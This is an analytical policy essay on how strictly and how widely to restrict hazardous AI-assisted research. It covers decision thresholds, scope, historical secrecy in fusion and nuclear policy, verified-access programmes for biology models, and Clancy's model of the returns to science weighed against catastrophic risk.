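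Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies information, but much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in laboratory skill and physical materials. For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on the pace of AI progress instead of on harm.

The method estimates only the harm side of the decision rule, leaving out AI's defensive uses and the value of the legitimate work that restrictions would prevent. The $1 billion figure is therefore a limit on harm, and the method cannot show whether the harm avoided would outweigh the benefits lost. The method also has the least evidence in biology, where the harm could be greatest.

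### Should a catastrophe outweigh everything else?

If H is large enough, the decision rule blocks almost everything. At H = 10 billion L, it blocks any result with more than about a 1 in 10 billion chance of being hazardous. Nobody can reliably estimate probabilities this small, so decisions would depend on guesses.

Defenders of expected harm can reply that a very large H is still finite, and that ignoring it because it is inconvenient would be reckless. They can also point out that blocking research has catastrophic risks. If one harmless result in 50,000 would have prevented an equally bad disaster, L is at least H/50,000, so H is at most 50,000L, which is within the range where the screen in the example is useful. Anthony Fauci made a related argument about the bird flu experiments when he told the Senate committee that "nature itself is the most dangerous bioterrorist". The strength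 of this reply depends on how often such research helps to prevent pandemics, which experts dispute.

The alternative is a hard limit on total risk, regardless of the benefits. Governments already use similar language. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

One argument for a hard limit is that small risks add up. The screen in the example misses 5 hazards in every million results, so it misses 50 in every ten million, even if every decision follows the rule. Averages are also unreliable when one disaster could end the research whose benefits were supposed to outweigh the harm. And under a hard limit, scientists cannot justify more risk by exaggerating the value of their projects.

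Suppose a government allows an average of at most one missed hazard per million results. With the bell curves used earlier, the detection rate has to rise to 99 percent, which raises the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 percent. For every million results, the screen then blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones and catches 4 more hazards. The decision rule would give this threshold if H were about 39,000L, so the government has implicitly set a value for H relative to L, even if it never discussed one. If the limit is instead one missed hazard across all research, and the number of results doubles, the false-positive rate has to rise again, to about 8 percent.

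A limit of zero would require blocking everything unless the classifier were perfect. Any other limit has to be enforced with the same uncertain estimates of risk. To show that no more than one allowed result in a million is hazardous, auditors would need to examine about three million allowed results and find no hazards. The journals' 90,000 manuscripts are 3 percent of that.

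## How much does a narrower scope save?

The calculations about strictness changed the threshold but kept the same list of hazards. Whoever writes a rule also has to choose its scope, the range of subjects and outcomes that count as hazardous. At an airport, the scanner's sensitivity is a threshold and the list of banned items is the scope. When officials add liquids to the list, travellers lose their water bottles even if the scanner identifies every bottle correctly.

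Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 research projects would lead to misuse. A screen blocks every project within its scope and, by mistake, 1 percent of the harmless projects outside it:

| Projects in scope | Misuse prevented | Rule blocks | Error blocks | Harmless projects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 88 | 99 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 982 | 90 | 1,072 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 4,980 | 50 | 5,030 |

The loss grows 27-fold as the scope widens, even though the error rate is 1 percent in every row. The number of projects blocked by mistake falls, because fewer projects remain outside the scope to be misjudged. With 5,000 projects in scope, a perfect classifier would save only 50 of the 5,030 lost projects.

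Each widening also prevents less misuse per harmless project lost. Going from 100 projects to 1,000 prevents six more cases of misuse, with about 150 harmless projects lost for each case. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prevents two more, with about 2,000 lost for each, so it is worthwhile only if one case of misuse does more harm than losing 2,000 harmless projects.

Companies sometimes report a narrower set of restrictions as a gain in accuracy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, it said its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, a task the company had previously restricted. Other dual-use tasks, such as writing code to exploit those vulnerabilities, still went to weaker models.

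Scope and strictness can also change in opposite directions. For example, NIH's draft biosafety policy widens the scope but eases the rules for low-risk work.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had an unusually wide scope for an American secrecy law. Its "restricted data" included all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material to generate power. Officials normally have to decide to classify information, but restricted data was what lawyers call "born secret". It was secret as soon as it existed, whoever produced it, until the Atomic Energy Commission released it.

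In 1951 the commission began paying for secret research on generating electricity from nuclear fusion, which joins light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. A fusion reactor would also release neutrons that could turn uranium into plutonium for bombs. The research therefore lay on a possible route to weapons material, which makes the secrecy a rule block in the terms used here.

Britain and the Soviet Union had secret fusion programmes too. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov broke the secrecy in April 1956 with a lecture at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, the three countries made public their work on magnetic fusion, which uses magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel. Their scientists found that they had independently invented some of the same devices.

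The value of openness became clearer ten years later, in 1968, when Soviet scientists reported that a ring-shaped device called a tokamak held hot fuel far better than rival designs. Many Western physicists doubted it, so a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the result in 1969. Princeton then converted its largest fusion machine, which used a competing design, into a tokamak. Under the secrecy of the early 1950s, American physicists might have spent years longer on the weaker design.

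Parts of laser fusion stayed secret for much longer. Lasers compress a tiny pellet of fuel, and some of the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. In one version, the lasers heat the inside of a small metal case, which gives off X-rays that compress the pellet. The Department of Energy kept much about these targets secret until December 1993, although scientists in other countries had already published work on similar ones. The National Ignition Facility in California used this version in 2022, when a pellet first released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

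Nobody knows how many years the secrecy delayed progress. Fusion power has proved so difficult that even open research would probably not have produced a working reactor by 1958. Scientists with security clearances continued the research throughout, so the country still got the results but lost outside critics and collaborators. A cumulative constraint on a research AI could do more damage, because it could prevent the results from being produced.

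### Tall fences around narrow areas

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology. In August 1982, the Defense Department stopped the presentation of more than 100 unclassified papers at an engineering conference in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, known as the Corson report after its chairman, Dale Corson.

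The panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication. It recommended "tall fences around narrow areas". Most university research would have no restrictions, and the government would classify the few areas that needed strong protection. For a small grey zone between them, the panel accepted lighter controls if a technology met four conditions:

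- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

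The last condition limits restrictions to cases where they could work, but a hazard-proximity rule omits it, since a result's distance from a weapon does not depend on who else has the result. The first and third conditions exclude most of the distant stepping stones that a cumulative constraint is meant to catch.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 turned much of this advice into policy in September 1985. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, not proprietary or industrial work. If national security required controls on federally funded fundamental research, the government had to classify it.

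The directive left existing laws in force, including the Atomic Energy Act, so American physicists have worked under both models at once. Theorists can normally publish freely about stars, but may not if their equations apply to warheads. Nobody has counted the papers that this narrower approach saved. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research moved some of biology back towards a wide scope, because it covers any agent that could produce a listed outcome.

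### The security case for a wide scope

A narrow rule protects little if someone can deduce the secret from material the rule doesn't cover. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance or access to secret files, worked out much of how a hydrogen bomb functions from public documents and interviews. The government persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article, arguing that it contained restricted data. Only a very wide rule could cover information gathered this way. The rule still failed, because a Wisconsin newspaper published similar material that September and the government dropped its lawsuit.

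Narrow lists also go out of date. In a 2018 paper, Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. They wanted a better vaccine, but critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. The US policy on dual-use research at the time covered 15 listed agents and toxins. Horsepox was not among them, though a rule based on outcomes could have covered it.

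The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a wide scope with narrow lists. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, and it permits the same chemicals for medicine, farming, research and other peaceful purposes. Inspectors concentrate on the listed chemicals. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England in 2018, although using them as weapons was already illegal.

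This works because a chemical's purpose determines whether it is legal. A rule on knowledge that also went by purpose would exempt most science, but it would lose the main advantage of a cumulative constraint, which is that it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. That matters because someone could later use a result published for a harmless purpose to complete a weapon.

A more limited approach is to restrict certain data. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that a group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. This would withhold one necessary ingredient while leaving most biological data open. It would protect less if a model could learn the same patterns from the remaining data.

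### Choosing people instead of subjects

AI companies have also begun to narrow their rules by person, giving users they have checked access to subjects that remain closed to the public.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic says the programme also includes Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Safeguards in other subjects stay in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and as of September 2026 only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. The company was working with the government to extend access to more domestic and foreign partners.

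OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology launched in April 2026. The main terms come from OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*:

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | Organisations with a business agreement, and laboratories at US universities |
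| What opens up | General models, for the uses approved in the application | Everyday research in the Discovery tier, advanced biology in the Research tier |
| What stays closed | Any use outside the approved application | Research-tier models for Discovery users, and all use by outsiders |

Under the trusted access terms, an organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insider threats, such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate. It must name someone to watch for these threats, and it must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund.

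Checking users can reduce collateral blocking under the decision rule for thresholds. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 members of the public who ask a certain question mean harm, but only 1 in a million verified scientists do. If the harm is 100,000 times the value of a legitimate answer, the rule blocks any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hazardous. The company should therefore refuse the public but answer verified scientists who ask the same question.

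But credentials do not guarantee good intentions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the users were scientists in all five cases of research with possible weapons uses that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A state laboratory could easily supply an institutional address and a plausible research plan.

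### Researchers without the right institution

Verified access helps only researchers who can get it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan complains that their university has no institutional account and that researchers there often pay for AI themselves. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked their question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus multiplies in it. Another user warns that scientists in Brazil, who already have less equipment and computing power, will fall further behind.

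Some researchers at American universities still face the restrictions. A doctoral student in immunology, whose department pays for a personal account, writes that the restrictions affect half of their work. An email address from an approved university doesn't exempt a researcher, because OpenAI does not extend one approval to every department or laboratory.

These are anonymous complaints from people with a reason to be annoyed, so they cannot show how many scientists are shut out, but the companies' own terms support the main point. OpenAI accepts applications from organisations but not individuals, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a scheme for selected institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

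In the example with 1,000 projects in scope, the rule blocked 982 harmless ones. Suppose scientists who can get verified access do 70 percent of this work, and access opens 90 percent of what they need. The access programme then restores 619 projects and leaves 363 blocked. Scientists without access would have done 295 of those, so they lose all their harmless projects, while the average loss across all scientists is 37 percent.

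The immunology student proposes checking individuals every year, using identity documents, grant numbers, publications and a questionnaire. This would be fairer and recover more research, but it would lose the protection that OpenAI expects an employer to provide, since a scientist working alone has no colleague to review access or report misconduct. The student concedes that background checks would be harder for people outside the United States.

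### When the results leave the laboratory

Verification works best when the danger lies in the help a model gives, such as correcting one person's failed experiment. An autonomous research AI also produces results that other people can use. Once a laboratory publishes those results, the relevant risk is the chance that some reader will misuse them, rather than the 1 in a million chance that the verified scientist who asked for them means harm.

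OpenAI forbids approved organisations to pass access to GPT-Rosalind on to outside users. This keeps the model's abilities within the group, but the trusted access terms allow uses such as vaccine development and public health work, which are of little use unless the findings are shared more widely. Information could also leave the group if OpenAI trained its models on users' data. OpenAI does not do this by default with enterprise customers' data, but its enterprise privacy arrangements do not automatically apply to its academic plan.

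Autonomous systems could also pass knowledge on before anyone publishes it. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI scientists to delegate parts of a project to other agents and to people, sometimes at other institutions. If a verified laboratory's AI asks an outside agent to analyse its data, that agent's owner may learn something that the laboratory needed approval to discover. Someone would have to check every agent and person involved, and keep track of the knowledge they had accumulated between them.

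Keeping all the results inside a verified group would avoid publication, but a larger group is more likely to leak. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking a dangerous result, independently of the others. With 10 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 10 percent. With 200, it is 86 percent. Admitting the researchers in Taiwan and Brazil would save more science but make a leak more likely.

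A developer could instead check twice, first when a scientist asks for access and again before a result leaves the group. The second check would have to assess the risk that a member of the public would misuse the result, given what is already known, so it would itself be a cumulative constraint. Verified scientists could pursue more research this way, but some of their results would stay secret, as American fusion research did until 1958.

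## What is the lost research worth, and against what risk?

A rule that suppresses research is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds the good the research would have done. The threshold calculations gave only the ratio of the two for single results. The economist Matt Clancy estimates both for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

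Clancy, who ran the innovation policy programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether speeding up science could do more harm than good. Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. A year of science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils", in which small groups can use new biology to kill on an enormous scale.

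### A year of science and a year of danger

Clancy begins with a parent who can give up a year of science to delay the time of perils by a year. During the time of perils, everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year. The parent's child and future grandchild would each have a lifetime welfare of U. If the child dies early, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of danger lowers expected welfare by 2dU.

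The grandchild also gains from the extra science, since discoveries take decades to spread. If higher income raises lifetime welfare by a share x and better health raises it by a share y, the gain is about (x + y)U. The parent should therefore prefer the science as long as

d < (x + y)/2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 percent, which adds about 0.125 percent to welfare. A year of science also lengthens lives by about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of d is half the sum of 0.125 and 0.26 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year.

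The full model covers the whole world and allows for delays. Clancy assumes that research takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the benefits start in 74 years. The danger starts in 15 years, and an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. The break-even value of d falls to between 0.13 and 0.15 percent, depending on how the model treats health.

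Some of the inputs are guesses. For example, Clancy assumes that stopping science for a year would slow technological progress by a quarter. That estimate is based partly on patent citations and partly on a judgment about how well inventors could manage with older science.

### Two very different forecasts

To estimate the danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Up to 89 "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and 14 biosecurity experts answered the relevant questions after exchanging arguments. Clancy converted their answers into yearly risks:

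| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per year in the time of perils | 0.0021% of people | 0.0385% of people |
| Equivalent to repeating the Covid deaths of 2021 | every 48 years | every 2.5 years |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Pausing science is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–470 years |

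A return of 68 means that a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy's preferred figure is about 60, though the preferred figure was 220 in an earlier version of the work. A simpler treatment of health gives returns of 326 and 239, mostly because it assumes that a year of science raises population growth permanently.

If we ignore extinction, science is well worth its risks under both forecasts. At today's population, the experts' forecast implies about 3.1 million expected deaths from one extra year of danger, and the superforecasters' forecast implies about 170,000. That danger comes only once, but on Clancy's assumptions about mortality, a year of science prevents about 340,000 deaths a year for decades once its benefits have spread.

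Extinction changes the result because it would also end everything that might have followed. The last row of the table measures the future in years of present welfare, each equal to the welfare of everyone alive today over one year. The experts' extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. Anyone who accepts the experts' figure and expects civilisation to last many more centuries should prefer the pause.

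Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, and gives three reasons. Forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower odds of extinction. People who worried most about AI also gave higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an older study, experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place.

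The last reason is weak, because if the true expected number of attacks was 2.75 and attacks were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 24 percent. The asteroid answers are better evidence of bias, but they cannot show that a particular estimate for biology is 140 times too high.

Clancy gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right. If they are, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that new science still affects when the danger starts, and a 50 percent chance that faster science cannot make the world safe sooner. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth its extinction risk.

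Clancy acknowledges that even a 6 percent chance can outweigh the benefits of science if the loss is large enough. With the returns in the table, the danger in those cases alone would outweigh them if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. That rough figure leaves out the cases in which faster science lowers the risk of extinction, which could offset the loss. Clancy is reluctant to trust a model so far outside historical experience, and so declines to settle the question this way.

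### How much should the far future count?

Clancy discounts future benefits by 2 percent a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. Of this, 1.6 percentage points is Clancy's 2023 estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI. AI has advanced quickly since then, and a higher discount rate would weaken the case for science. At 2 percent, a benefit 74 years away counts 30 percent as much as an equal harm 15 years away, and at 5 percent it counts only 5 percent as much.

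Critics object that any constant discount rate makes the far future almost worthless. At 1 percent a year, a person's welfare 10,000 years from now counts for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the same welfare today. By the same reasoning, people 10,000 years ago would have been justified in choosing a slightly better meal over the existence of every later civilisation.

One reply is that the discount reflects ignorance rather than indifference. People 10,000 years ago had no idea how their choices would affect us, so they had little reason to give up a meal for our sake. This reply is good for most decisions but weaker for extinction, whose effects would certainly last.

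The objection also applies to only part of Clancy's model. The 2 percent rate covers the period in which past trends still hold, and readers choose the value of whatever follows. As a guide, Clancy considers a future much like the present, with a constant population and incomes growing by 1 percent a year. That future would be worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and 19,000 years at 0.05 percent. By the same formula, it would be worth about 1,750 years at 0.2 percent, a rate used in an earlier Open Philanthropy report. That value is enough to favour a pause under the experts' forecasts but not under the superforecasters'.

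Another answer is to let the discount rate fall over time. Suppose we think the correct rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent, and average the weights the two rates give to each future year. This is equivalent to discounting at about 1 percent a year over the next decade, but only 0.17 percent a year over the next thousand years. The rate falls because nearly all the weight left on distant years comes from the lower rate.

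The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should usually value preventing it less. If humanity faced a one in six chance of extinction every century, it would last about six more centuries on average, so preventing one disaster would save less than it seems. Six centuries is above the experts' threshold of 95 to 470 years, but far below the superforecasters'.

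The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published evaluations of Clancy's work in November 2024, including Hinge (2024) and Lewis (2024). They covered replication, the choice of economic and pandemic parameters, and further checks on the results. Clancy published a reply the following month.

### Blocking some science instead of all of it

A cumulative constraint would block only part of science, so its benefits and harms need not fall by the same share. Let B be the benefits of a year of science, and H the expected harm from the extra year of danger it brings. If a rule removes a share b of the benefits and a share r of the harm, it is worth having when

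rH > bB, or r/b > B/H

The ratio r/b measures how well the rule targets danger. Stopping all science for a year makes both r and b equal to 1. A perfectly targeted rule would have r equal to 1 and b close to 0.

Clancy's estimates supply values for B and H. In the model with more realistic health gains, B is 69 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 66 under the experts', in the same units as the returns above. Expected deaths from disasters short of extinction add 1 unit to H under the superforecasters' forecasts and 18 under the experts'. The part of H that comes from extinction rises in proportion to the value of the future. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, it is 68 when the future is worth 19,000 years, and so about 3.6 at 1,000 years. Under the experts' forecasts, it is about 505 at 1,000 years.

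The following table is an illustration, and its figures are only as good as the forecasts. It shows how large r/b must be for a rule to be worth having:

| Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring extinction) | 69 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.01 |

A rule that blocks 5 percent of the benefits and 40 percent of the harm has an r/b of 8. If the future is worth 1,000 years, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that this rule prevents harm worth 1.8 units and loses benefits worth 3.5 units, so it does more harm than good. Under the experts' forecasts, it prevents harm worth 209 units and loses benefits worth 3.3 units.

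Under the superforecasters' forecasts, whether the rule is worth having depends on how precise it is. If a narrower scope reduced the lost benefits to 2 percent without letting more harm through, the rule would be worth having. Under the experts' forecasts, even an imprecise rule is worth having, provided it prevents some of the harm. People who disagree about the forecasts will therefore disagree about how much legitimate research a rule can acceptably block, even if they agree on what it would block.

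The share r could also be zero if the dangerous discoveries are already in print and need only AI or better laboratory tools to become usable. Clancy considers this possibility under the heading "We're Too Late". A rule that blocked new biology would then lose the benefits of that research without reducing the danger. Other laboratories can also reduce r by making the same discoveries, as happened with fission.

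Blocking research earlier to raise r also raises b. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Clancy cited the mathematician John von Neumann's view that nobody can separate dangerous technologies from harmless ones more than five or ten years ahead. Demand for video games, for instance, funded chips that process many things in parallel. Those chips and a web full of text later made large language models possible. Preventing language models at their source would have meant restricting games and online forums.

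### Is delay a small price for safety?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* argues that delay matters very little compared with extinction. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 10 million years on average, so it would be worth delaying technology by up to 10 million years to achieve that reduction. On this view, the benefits that a cumulative constraint delays hardly matter if the constraint makes survival even slightly more likely.

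The argument depends on giving the welfare of people who may never exist the same weight as ours. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would object much more to a delay, because many of those people would die before the benefits arrived. The argument also applies only to delays. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe, so a constraint that stopped progress for good could cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

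In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with materials as common as glass and metal. Governments there could not protect their cities by controlling uranium, and some of the millions of people able to build a bomb would use one.

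The hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. If this is right, a hazard-proximity rule could be valuable because it would stop researchers before they reach that technology. But nobody can measure how close a result is to a technology that nobody has imagined. A fixed list of forbidden capabilities would miss it, while a ban on anything that might lead to it could cover most of science.

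Bostrom doubts that the world could stop technological development in general, and prefers to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Much stronger policing could also help, but it would require surveillance that many people would find intolerable. The hypothesis therefore supports some form of control, but only sometimes restrictions on research.

### Can growth make the world safer?

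In *Life and Growth* (2016), the economist Charles Jones modelled whether a richer society would choose to take fewer risks. In his model, as people grow richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their welfare, while their lives become more worth protecting. They therefore move research from growth to safety, and growth slows.

In Clancy's model, for example, a year of life at today's average income is worth 2 units of welfare, or about two years' income. If income rises tenfold, a year of life is worth 4.3 units, and people would give up 43 times today's yearly income for it. The tenfold rise in income therefore increases the amount they would pay to survive by a factor of about 21.

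Aschenbrenner used a similar idea to argue that risk could first rise and then fall as the economy grows. On this view, even a short period of stagnation could reduce humanity's chances of survival by prolonging the dangerous middle period. The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), finds that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

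Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9 percent. If technology develops twice as fast and the world gets through in 25 years, the total falls to 2.5 percent, provided the yearly risk stays the same.

Clancy's main model gives a different result because faster science starts the time of perils earlier but does not end it earlier, so each year of delay shortens that period by a year. A pause would gain nothing if science brought forward both the danger and its cure. Whether faster science also ends the danger sooner is probably the most important disagreement between the models.

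Acceleration can still make things worse. In a 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this typically requires extreme policy failures or risks that come directly from moving faster, such as rushing to use an untested technology. Thorstad doubts that wealth would reduce the worst risks at all. According to a *Summary* of the argument, the original model assumes that consumption drives the risk, but in practice technology seems more likely to drive it. Rich countries may also keep building dangerous weapons because they fear one another.

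A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, thought that the case for speed fails if the peak risk is high enough. If the dangerous stage carries a 90 percent total chance of extinction, passing through it twice as fast would reduce that only to about 68 percent. It may then be better to wait before entering that stage, especially if people use the time to make it safer. The commenter suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same.

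These models mostly compare faster and slower progress across the whole economy, but a cumulative constraint would slow some kinds of research and not others. If it stopped dangerous work but not research on defences, it could reduce the risk without slowing growth much. If it stopped research on defences too, it could prolong the dangerous stage.

### Defences that nobody invents

Developing vaccines, tests and treatments for engineered diseases requires much of the same knowledge as engineering the diseases. Clancy points out that scientists have turned quickly to studying new threats. About 5 percent of the academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid. If rules had blocked earlier work on coronaviruses, those scientists could have had much less to build on.

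The forecasters also seem to expect the danger to shrink. Clancy's analysis of the experts' answers gives a 0.41 percent yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity between 2030 and 2050, and 0.13 percent in the following 50 years. If the risk stayed at the higher rate for those 50 years, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be 19 percent instead of 6 percent. The forecasters did not say how much of the fall they attributed to new defences, so the difference is an upper estimate of how much a rule that blocked those defences would raise the chance of such a pandemic.

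Even modest defences can make up for an earlier start to the danger. In Clancy's model, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about one-fiftieth to the total exposure. An extra year of science leaves the risk of extinction unchanged if it permanently lowers the yearly risk by about 2 percent, which is about eight times the typical reduction in ordinary mortality from a year of science. Research in general probably won't lower the risk that much, but research on vaccines or early detection might. If a rule blocks that research, b includes the lost medical benefits, and r falls because the world is less able to stop an attack.

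### Temporary and permanent blocks

In Clancy's model, a one-year pause sets medical progress back by about seven months, after which it continues at the usual pace. Some people die who would have lived, but later generations still get nearly all the benefits. A permanent ban can do much more harm. Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year for 30 years, until a better one replaces it. A five-year delay would lead to 500,000 more deaths, and a permanent ban would lead to 3 million if nobody finds a substitute.

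A ten-year delay spares people ten years of danger, but those who come afterwards face the same yearly risk unless something changes in the meantime. Clancy's 2 percent yearly chance of a radically different world implies an 18 percent chance of such a change within ten years. People could also use the time to build defences.

A permanent block could prevent the danger for much longer if everyone obeyed it. The rule would have to meet the condition for being worthwhile again each year, because b and r would change. It would prevent less harm as outsiders rediscovered the blocked results, and it might lose more benefits as more of the research that would have built on those results went undone.

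A cumulative constraint tends to become permanent, because a system cannot unlearn what brought it close to a forbidden capability. The constraint's designers could make every block expire unless reviewers renewed it. Reviewers would check whether new defences had reduced the harm and whether others already had the knowledge. They could then release a blocked result about a pathogen once a vaccine existed, provided the rule had allowed someone to develop the vaccine.
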